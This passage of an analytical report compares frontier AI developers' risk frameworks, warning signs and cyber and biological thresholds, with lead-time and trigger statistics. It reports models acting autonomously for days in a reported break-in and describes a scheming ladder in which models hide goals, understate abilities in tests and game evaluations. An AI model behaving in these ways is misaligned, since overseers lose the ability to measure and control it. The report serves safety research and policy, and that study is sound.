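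Both readings have some basis in the text. The phrase OpenAI relied on appears in the column of risks, and the framework describes the safeguards as specific to those risks. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy does not create the risk, so it does not need the safeguard. But the entry in the safeguards column mentions large-scale internal use but not autonomy, so the critics could fairly ask why OpenAI had not added autonomy there if it meant to require it.

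OpenAI's reading also made the safeguard hard for outsiders to check, because they could not easily tell whether the model lacked long-range autonomy or OpenAI had set a high bar for finding it. The framework gives no test score that would establish this capability. It lists long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", which are capabilities that do not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking.

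The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all internal runs in which models used tools. This confirms a gap in monitoring but does not show that the framework had required OpenAI to close it.

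Several experts also thought that the models in the break-in had reached the Critical level. Johnson leaned towards that view but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these flaws qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating and pointed to its continuing review. When it rated Astra Critical in September, its evidence included a chain of flaws that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

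An agreed indicator for autonomy, such as the length of task a model completes without human direction, would have turned much of this dispute into a question about a measurement. OpenAI and its critics could still have disagreed about whether the company ran the test properly and which safeguards should follow.

### Obstacles among willing developers

Secrecy would hinder even developers that wanted to cooperate. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a private version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. If OpenAI had published the tasks, future models could have trained on them, and the full results would have shown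 attackers how to exploit flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed.

A detailed test of whether a model can troubleshoot the production of a dangerous pathogen may itself help someone trying to produce one. OpenAI argues that companies cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI allows itself to redact published results to protect intellectual property as well as safety, while Anthropic withholds details of its training methods and of some organisations it works with. Outside readers may be unable to tell which reason explains a particular omission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the scope of its redactions, and under the company's policy outside reviewers see the full text or something close to it. A shared indicator could build on this arrangement by having independent testers keep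 the tasks private and publish the procedure and scores. However, competition law limits what rivals can arrange among themselves, and somebody would have to choose the testers.

Some disagreement is scientific. Pistillo, of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers replace their differing thresholds with a standard list of precursor capabilities, simpler skills thought necessary for a dangerous one. He concedes that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, and that an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. By comparison, Anthropic's best models doubled their average progress through the 32-step simulated attack in about five months. Pistillo suggests starting where experts already agree and using a faster body such as the Frontier Model Forum. This would save time, but the first shared warning signs might then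 cover the least disputed dangers instead of the worst.

Reasonable developers can respond differently to the same evidence about biological risk. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high, and the longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. One developer might strengthen its safeguards, as Anthropic did, while another waits for better evidence. A shared minimum standard could establish in advance what developers do while the evidence remains unclear.

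Developers also sell different products. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier for each release condition:

harm under a release condition = multiplier × harm under public online access

The multiplier is 1 for public online access, where the model stays on the developer's servers. It is lower when only vetted users have access, and it can exceed 1 when anyone can download the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose the multipliers are 0.2 for vetted users and 3 for a free download (these numbers are also invented). Offering a model as a free download would then cause 15 times as much expected harm as limiting it to vetted users. A developer with a small group of vetted users could reasonably object to a rule that required it to have the same safeguards as a developer that lets anyone download its model.

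Release conditions also affect how developers should test. OpenAI tailors its tests to the access it expects users to have. For example, it says it might train a model further if it plans to release the weights, because an attacker could do the same. A shared procedure would therefore need either to set separate test conditions for different kinds of release or to require the most demanding test from everyone. The second option is simpler to audit but makes some companies pay for tests that have little to do with their products.

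### Has there been a race to the bottom?

Anterola and colleagues warn that incomparable thresholds can lead to a race to the bottom, in which developers weaken their safety standards under pressure from one another. Several changes in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework came shortly after reports that the company had cut its safety reviews short. An early assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the document's structure but argued that it committed the company to little, because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. Anthropic loosened its pause pledge and dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

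OpenAI also missed its own deadline for updating its 2025 framework. It had expected to do so before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. A Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 is weaker evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

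Other moves went in the opposite direction. OpenAI paused training, delayed Astra and restricted access to its cyber functions, although each step gave competitors time to catch up. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In April, two months after loosening its pledge, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported second-hand, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its planned stock-market listing.

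Competition can also spread stricter practices. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced comparable filters against biological misuse. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top" when it published its first policy.

The evidence shows that promises have become more conditional, but not that safeguards in use have become weaker overall. Anthropic made its change in response to a race it expected. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's pauses are only limited evidence of restraint, because they followed a serious security failure that it had to repair anyway. They do not show whether it would have paused for a test result alone while a rival was about to release a comparable model.

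The conditional promises also increase the need for common measurements, since a developer that ties its own caution to its rivals' conduct needs a reliable way to observe it. Anthropic now looks partly to the law for this. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger depends in part on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he proposes principles for legislation. In the worked example, a developer that cannot risk being strict alone would welcome such a requirement, provided it applied to its rivals and somebody could check whether they complied.

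## How early should a shared warning sign fire?

OpenAI's first Critical rating for cyber came only about seven months after its first High rating, and the company had to pause much of its work on Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. A shared warning sign would have to fire early enough for developers to prepare. But if it fires too early, almost every model will set it off, and it won't help anyone decide which models need attention.

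### Precursor capabilities and zones

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) takes up the Venice scientists' call for early-warning thresholds and proposes breaking each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities. A precursor is a simpler skill without which the dangerous one would be impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to pick the lock, which requires precise work with tools, which requires being able to hold them. The idea comes from event-tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

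The proposal then orders the precursors in zones by how close each brings a model to the red line. Pistillo and Stix illustrate this with a ladder for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In the lowest zones, a model can reason about itself and about the people who might oversee it. Further up, it can reason about hiding its goals and about what it would lose if someone discovered them. Higher still, it can deceive in practice, for instance by understating its abilities in a test, and then do so under strong oversight. At the top, it can game its evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix recommend that a full version show the links between skills as a network.

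Developers would report each precursor when they first find it in testing, before they release the model. Pistillo and Stix suggest sending the reports to government AI safety institutes. At the time of the proposal, developers usually published such findings on release or later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, until August.

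Pistillo and Stix expect precursors to help developers agree because existing thresholds differ between companies and cover only some of the steps towards a dangerous capability. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) likewise lists harmonised warning signs among the benefits of precursors. The 2024 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already overlapped in part. All three developers had broken autonomy into smaller skills, and each list included acquiring resources and some form of making or sustaining copies of the model.

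The argument is plausible, since two companies can more easily agree on whether a model can rent a server by itself than on whether it gives "significant" uplift. But they would also have to agree on which skills to list and which zone to put each one in, and their disagreements about the danger could reappear in those choices.

### How much notice a sign gives

For some capabilities, developers can estimate the notice in months. Suppose they measure a capability by the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need, and this length doubles at a steady rate. Then:

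lead time = doubling time × log2(threshold / indicator)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the warning sign and the threshold. If the warning sign is set at 2 hours and the threshold at 16, there are three doublings (2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 to 16). The table shows how much notice this gives at three rates of progress, and how much is left if a model passes the warning sign just after a test and the next test is six months away. The last column shows where the warning sign would have to be set to give two years' notice, ignoring delays in testing.

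| Doubling time | Notice from a 2-hour sign | Notice left if the next test is six months later | Sign needed for two years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 20 months | 14 months | About 80 minutes |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months | 15 minutes |
| 89 days | 9 months | 3 months | About 3 minutes |

These rates come from published estimates. The slowest is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025. In May and June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published estimates of about four months. The fastest is METR's January 2026 estimate for progress since 2024. METR later issued a correction that lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. All of these estimates predate Astra's release, so developers would need to look for newer ones before setting a warning sign.

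Two years of warning is a realistic amount to want. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, though it gives no breakdown. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the sign would have to fire at 15-minute tasks, a length that leading models had already passed by 2025 on METR's measurements. Some preparation therefore has to start without waiting for a sign, such as protection against the most capable cyberattackers, which would take years.

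Other responses take less time to prepare. Suppose a developer needs six months to prepare tighter controls on who can use a model, tests every three months, and finds that the length of tasks its models can complete doubles every four months. It then needs nine months' notice, or 2.25 doublings, so a sign set at about 3 hours 20 minutes would be early enough. A developer can do the same calculation for any response, which suggests setting several signs for each danger and tying the earliest ones to the responses that take longest to prepare.

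The calculation depends on accurate measurement. If a weak test suggests that a model can manage only two-hour tasks when it can manage four-hour ones, the warning comes one doubling time late. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The formula does not apply to every danger, either. A novice's chance of producing a pathogen, for example, cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

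### Early signs and false alarms

Moving a sign earlier gives more notice but makes it less selective. In an invented example, developers test 20 models in a year, of which 18 can complete two-hour tasks and 3 can complete eight-hour tasks. A sign at two hours produces 18 alerts, so it hardly helps anyone decide which models to examine first. A sign at eight hours picks out only 3 models, but it leaves just one doubling before the threshold, which is about seven, four or three months at the three rates above.

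False alarms cause problems even when they trigger only a closer assessment. They take up the time of the few people who can run the more demanding tests, and staff who have seen a dozen false alerts may treat the next one as a formality.

Anthropic had to correct a warning sign that it had set to fire too early. Its first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. Anthropic had chosen this threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threat. In October 2024, it concluded that the ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests and faster preparation. A single company can make such a change quickly. If the sign had been shared, every participant would have had to follow the unnecessary requirement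 until the group agreed to change it, and a company that proposed the change might have appeared to be weakening the rules for its own benefit.

Zones can ease this trade-off because the response can grow as a model nears the red line. An early precursor might require only a confidential report, a later one a full assessment, and one close to the red line stronger safeguards. Pistillo and Stix tie early precursors to reporting, which is a light enough burden that false alarms do little harm. They would also protect the reported information more strictly as a model moves through the zones, classifying it if necessary.

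Pistillo and Apollo Research propose using precursors as triggers for safety commitments. This is harder to justify for the lowest zones. Today's leading models can probably reason about themselves to some degree, so a demanding safeguard tied to that skill would apply to nearly all of them without separating the more dangerous ones from the rest.

### Can a model skip a step?

If a dangerous capability requires a precursor, a model without the precursor cannot have the capability, so a reliable negative result is strong evidence of safety. A positive result is much weaker evidence of danger because a model can have the precursor without the capability, just as most people who can hold a tool cannot pick a lock. Precursors are therefore better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for predicting when it will appear.

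But not every step on a list will be necessary. Some steps in the scheming ladder are close to logically required. As Pistillo and Stix point out, a model cannot reason about undermining other people's oversight if it cannot reason that other people can affect it. Other steps may only be the usual route. For example, a model that is bad at finding unknown software flaws might still get into a company's network with a stolen password. AI models are often strong at some difficult tasks and weak at easier ones, so a list based on the order in which people learn skills could easily mislead.

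A model that lacks a skill, such as the ability to plan a long attack, may still be dangerous if a person or other software supplies it. Google DeepMind tries to account for this by testing models with additional software and computing power, so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build with them. Tests based on a shared list of precursors would need the same approach, because otherwise a negative result would apply only to the model on its own.

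Developers could add more routes to the list, as the proposed network of skills would allow. However, the more routes there are to a dangerous capability, the fewer skills they all share. The skills needed on every route tend to be basic ones that nearly every leading model already has. A precursor that distinguishes well between models is thus more likely to be one that some models can bypass. Developers would therefore still have to test for the dangerous capability itself, even in a model that had not shown every listed precursor.

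A model can also pass several steps between two tests. At a doubling time of 89 days, task length roughly quadruples in six months. A model that falls just short of two hours at one test could be close to eight hours at the next, six months later. Signs at two and four hours would then appear together, so the first would give the developer no advance warning of the second. More frequent light tests would help if they measured the right skills.

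Partway up the scheming ladder, a model becomes able to understate its abilities in a test. After that, a negative result could mean that the model lacks the next skill or is hiding it, so the tests become least reliable where the danger is greatest.

### The margins developers set themselves

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. The buffer was measured by the scale of training, counting both added computing and improvements in efficiency. In an example in its 2026 policy, Anthropic supposes that this measure grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how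 further progress would affect the test results.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had another margin, a checkpoint for models that could independently complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Until a model reached it, Anthropic considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out. Once a model reached it, the company would begin testing for the full thresholds and share an update on its progress. It also aimed to have its stronger ASL-3 security in place by then, or nearly so.

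The checkpoint was useful only while models remained below it, and testing beyond it proved much harder. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had an easily measured early sign, but no equally firm measurement between that sign and the threshold. It partly compensated by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for proof that the threshold had been crossed.

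Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, no longer includes the sixfold buffer or the checkpoint. It does say that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible", with less demanding safeguards attached.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the latest listed in late July 2026, still keeps a margin by using alert thresholds, which can draw on expert judgement as well as test results. The response to an alert has become more flexible. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, said that if a model reached an alert threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take additional steps such as more precise tests. Version 3.1 instead calls for a closer assessment and a response plan. It gives no figures for the alert thresholds, so outsiders cannot calculate how much notice they provide.

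One of the new tracked levels in version 3.1 resembles a zone on the scheming ladder. A model reaches this level when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the risks, including those from risky internal uses, and adds safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This response is lighter than the one for critical levels, which also requires a safety case.

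Google DeepMind can change its own alert thresholds. A shared sign would need similar flexibility, but if each company could change it alone, they would soon be using different signs. Developers could instead agree on how much notice they want and recalculate the sign together whenever the rate of progress changes. In the example above, if the doubling time fell from 207 days to four months, keeping 20 months' notice would mean lowering the sign from 2 hours to about 28 minutes. If leading models had already passed that point, the developers would have less than 20 months' notice and would have to prepare faster or slow their models' progress towards the threshold.

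## Can one cyber warning sign serve every developer?

The lowest cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose would require every developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes an entire simulated attack on a company's network at a rate distinguishable from zero. The test would use a fixed harness and 100 million tokens per run.

### Choosing the test

Anterola and colleagues judge possible indicators by three criteria from a 2025 method for modelling AI risk by Malcolm Murray and colleagues. The best models must still score well below the maximum, other groups must have replicated the results, and the score must bear directly on the risk, so that a higher score means a more dangerous model.

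Cybench fully meets only the replication criterion. Several companies have used it, but it is saturated, and each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, whereas an intruder has to link many skills. BountyBench is far from saturated, since models solve at most 5 of its 47 tasks on the first attempt. However, it covers only one phase of an attack, so Anterola and colleagues keep it as a secondary indicator.

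They choose The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, as their main indicator. It runs on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

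The range is easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. One part of OpenAI's definition of High requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model could complete the range without meeting that requirement, which is acceptable for an early-warning indicator.

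The range's main weakness is its lack of independent replication, which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. AISI has tested many models on it over time, but until another group runs the range, a shared warning sign based on it would depend on one government institute.

### What the models scored

The table combines AISI's published results with those that Anterola and colleagues collected. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result, as a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval.

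| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the source | 0.3–45%, 3–56% or 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
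| Mythos Preview, newer version (April 2026) | Not given | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Sources disagree about how often GPT-5.5 completed an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports one complete attack in ten runs. A week later, AISI put the figure at two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three in ten. Anterola and colleagues use two in ten and cite the system card, although the card's web version lists one in ten.

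AISI did not explain why its figure for GPT-5.5 changed, but chance alone could account for it if the results come from separate sets of runs. In ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a 27 per cent chance of completing exactly one attack, a 30 per cent chance of completing exactly two and a 20 per cent chance of completing exactly three.

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, first an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) and then a newer one. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave to the partners in its software-security programme. Anterola and colleagues treat six in ten simply as the more recent estimate, and their table pairs it with the 22-step average that AISI measured on the earlier version.

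If both versions were equally capable, a gap as wide as three against six would still appear about 37 per cent of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, which the earlier version had never done, so a real improvement is likely. A shared procedure would therefore have to specify which version of a model the developer must test and when it must test again.

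Anterola and colleagues list 15 runs for Opus 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex, both older models, but AISI ran each only five times at the full token budget. Five runs are too few to establish their claim that both models' success rates are below 5 per cent. Both models completed few steps on average, which is better evidence that they were far from finishing the attack.

By May 2026, the best model still failed four of ten runs, so the range was not saturated, but it probably has little room left to measure improvement in newer models. Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. AISI warned in April that ranges without defenders would stop distinguishing between the strongest models as capabilities improved, and by May it was developing harder ranges with active defences.

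Saturation matters less for the lowest trigger, which only has to separate models that can complete the attack from those that can't. In July 2026 this trigger still separated the leading closed models from open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, stalled around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5 got. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the leading models when Anthropic released it.

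AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap persisted, an open-weight model would match GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. AISI cautions, however, that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat April's jump. The warning would be particularly valuable before an open-weight model of that capability is released, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

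The fixed token budget affects open-weight models too. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget because a model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed with more. But attackers budget in money. AISI put the cost of a full run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could give DeepSeek's model about 70 times as many tokens. Testing models at equal token budgets may therefore understate the danger from cheap ones.

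### One lucky run

Anterola and colleagues don't want a single noisy result to decide the verdict. Their rule therefore uses the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval and fires only if that value is above zero. This doesn't solve the problem, because the lower end is above zero after any success at all. For one success in ten runs, it is the success rate p at which a model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

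1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.0025

That is only a quarter of one per cent, but it is still above zero. Any value above zero triggers the rule, so one lucky run is enough, even in a thousand.

A single success is still informative. A model that lacked a necessary skill would never complete the attack, so a genuine success proves that the model can sometimes do it. The difficulty is that two developers with equally capable models can easily get opposite verdicts. Suppose each model has a true success rate of 10 per cent and each developer makes ten runs:

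- chance of no success: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349
- chance of at least one success: 1 − 0.349 = 0.651
- chance of opposite verdicts: 2 × 0.349 × 0.651 ≈ 0.45

With thirty runs each, the chance of no success falls to 0.9^30 ≈ 0.042, and the chance of opposite verdicts to 2 × 0.042 × 0.958 ≈ 0.08. Anterola and colleagues require only that testers choose the number of runs in advance, so a developer that hoped to avoid the trigger could choose five. A model with a 10 per cent success rate would then have a 59 per cent chance of avoiding it.

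OpenAI's tests may show this kind of noise. The company uses 15 simulated networks and counts a model as passing if it succeeds at least once in 16 runs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario that involves evading a firewall, GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. Two models that each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each run would get different verdicts 30 per cent of the time, though GPT-5.4 may have been worse at this task.

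More runs make the verdict more consistent, but they also make a lucky success more likely. A better rule would fix the number of runs for everyone and require confirmation of an isolated success. For example, testers could make 30 runs and fire the trigger after two successes. If they saw exactly one, they would make 30 more and fire it if the model succeeded again. The table compares this rule with the simpler ones.

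| Rule | Fires if the true rate is 1% | Fires if the true rate is 10% | Opposite verdicts if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success in 10 runs | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| Any success in 30 runs | 26% | 96% | 8% |
| 30 runs, with 30 more after a single success | 9% | 95% | 9% |

For a model that almost never succeeds, the rule with confirmation triggers about as rarely as the ten-run rule, but it detects a model with a 10 per cent success rate far more reliably. At the price AISI gave for Opus, even 60 runs would cost about $5,100. Newer models may cost more, but the expense is still likely to be small for a frontier developer.

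Developers would also have to decide how reassured to be when a model never succeeds in testing. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time still has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten runs in a row. Testers need 29 runs without a success to rule out a 10 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 59 to rule out a 5 per cent rate. A developer could reasonably be required to meet one of these standards before claiming that its model is below the trigger.

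Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no boundary to a specific rate, such as 5 per cent, because a rate is easier to dispute. But any fixed number of runs sets the lowest rate the test can reliably detect, so developers have to choose a rate anyway, and it would be better to do so openly.

### From a completed attack to expected harm

To show what a cyber capability could mean outside a test, Anterola and colleagues estimate how much damage it might cause in a year. They consider ten types of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to the strategic compromise of a whole country. For each one, they multiply three numbers:

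added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One example is attacks that lock a large company's files for ransom. The model assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 per cent more with it, or 5,000 extra attempts. It also assumes a 60 per cent chance of success, based on Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones, and $4 million of harm per success. The estimated extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

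Across all ten types, a model like Mythos Preview with public online access would add a total of about $68 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this total by the factor described earlier for each release condition.

| Release condition | Assumed multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights free to download | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public online access | 1 | $68 billion |
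| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers for vetted users vary because some attackers are easier to keep out than others. An unskilled criminal will rarely pass an identity check, whereas a state's hackers can pose as a legitimate company.

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point, which is also the amount in the definition of catastrophic risk in SB-53, California's law on frontier AI. The comparison is loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the model adds up many small crimes over a year. To keep the modelled damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9).

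These figures depend heavily on assumptions made by Anterola and colleagues. They start from an outside estimate of $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year without AI, which has a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the result for public access ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose the split between types of attack so that it would add up to the total, and they chose the release multipliers without a source. If the multiplier for professional ransomware groups with vetted access were 0.05 instead of 0.009, the result for vetted access would also exceed $1 billion.

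The 60 per cent chance of success is also doubtful, because it comes from a network that has no defenders and that the model has already entered. Anterola and colleagues made a second estimate for the same kind of attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, from getting in to profiting from the attack. They took these chances from a ransomware study and got 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the first estimate. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $68 billion to about $52 billion.

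The model could also understate the harm, because it includes only the extra attempts and existing attackers could use AI too. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of the assumed 50 per cent, the harm would rise by another $20 billion.

It also leaves out defensive uses of AI, such as finding and repairing software flaws. About 73 per cent of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented half of this added harm, the total would fall to about $43 billion, and if they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain. The estimated harm from public access would therefore still exceed $1 billion, but defensive AI could also reduce the more sophisticated attacks that make up the rest.

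Anterola and colleagues say their trigger would still hold if the dollar figures changed, because it is based on the observed change from no complete attacks to some. Their calculation could not have justified the trigger anyway. It implies that an AI model that never completes The Last Ones would still add about $50 billion a year through common crime. If $1 billion were the limit for public access, developers would have to react long before an AI model completed the range. The calculation is more useful for comparing release conditions and identifying what auditors should measure, such as how often criminals pass a developer's identity checks.

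### What the lowest trigger leaves out

The trigger reacts when a model can carry out an attack alone, but attackers were already using weaker models to help them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Later, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. No model had yet completed The Last Ones, so the trigger would have given no warning of either case.

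The range doesn't test phishing or email fraud either, although they account for much of the harm in the expected-harm model. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds that rest on capability benchmarks alone. They propose Bayesian networks, which represent the factors behind an attack as linked probabilities that analysts can update with new evidence. Such a network could combine test scores with data on real attacks. It could also reflect that stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, whereas Anterola and colleagues treat password theft and ransomware as separate. But two developers could enter different probabilities and reach different conclusions, while they can hardly disagree about how many attacks a model completed.

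The trigger would also have fired later than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High since February 2026, although the model averaged only about 11 steps and never completed the attack. This weakens one argument for the trigger, that OpenAI recognised a meaningful threshold when the first complete attacks appeared in April. It isn't an argument against a common floor, since companies may act before the floor requires them to. In April the floor would have added little for OpenAI, but it would have required a response from Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold.

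The leading developers' more pressing decisions now concern higher levels of capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and said the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. Results from an undefended cyber range give little evidence of whether a model has reached Critical, because OpenAI's definition of that level concerns hardened systems. Anterola and colleagues propose further triggers for models that discover software flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened targets, but give no values for either.

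Existing tests offer little basis for a trigger on discovering flaws. Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym and report a best success rate of about 20 per cent, but Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74 per cent and considers the benchmark essentially saturated. CyberGym also gives the model a description of each flaw, so it mainly measures the ability to reproduce known flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Anterola and colleagues also cite a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which they consider enough to cross this level for open-source software.

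Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and models improve at them at different rates. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. It found one minor flaw in the code of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms.

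Developers could use an index of this kind as their common warning sign. It would depend less on any single test, and they could add harder tests as models mastered the old ones. But they would have to agree on which tests to include, how to weight them, and what index value should trigger the warning. Unlike a completed attack, that value doesn't correspond to anything a model has done.

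## Why is a shared biological warning sign harder to define?

The developers' policies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, which a model reaches when it helps people without expert training make a known weapon. Despite this agreement, Anterola and colleagues, who propose a common trigger for cyberattack, conclude that they cannot yet propose one for biology.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) was an early attempt to find common ground. It finds slight variations on this idea in six member companies' policies and calls them an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift". But the Forum doesn't specify a baseline and, as in its later advice on cyber risk, doesn't say how much help is "significant" or which combination of test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to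 assess a model further or add safeguards, because information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory.

### An attack has to succeed at every stage

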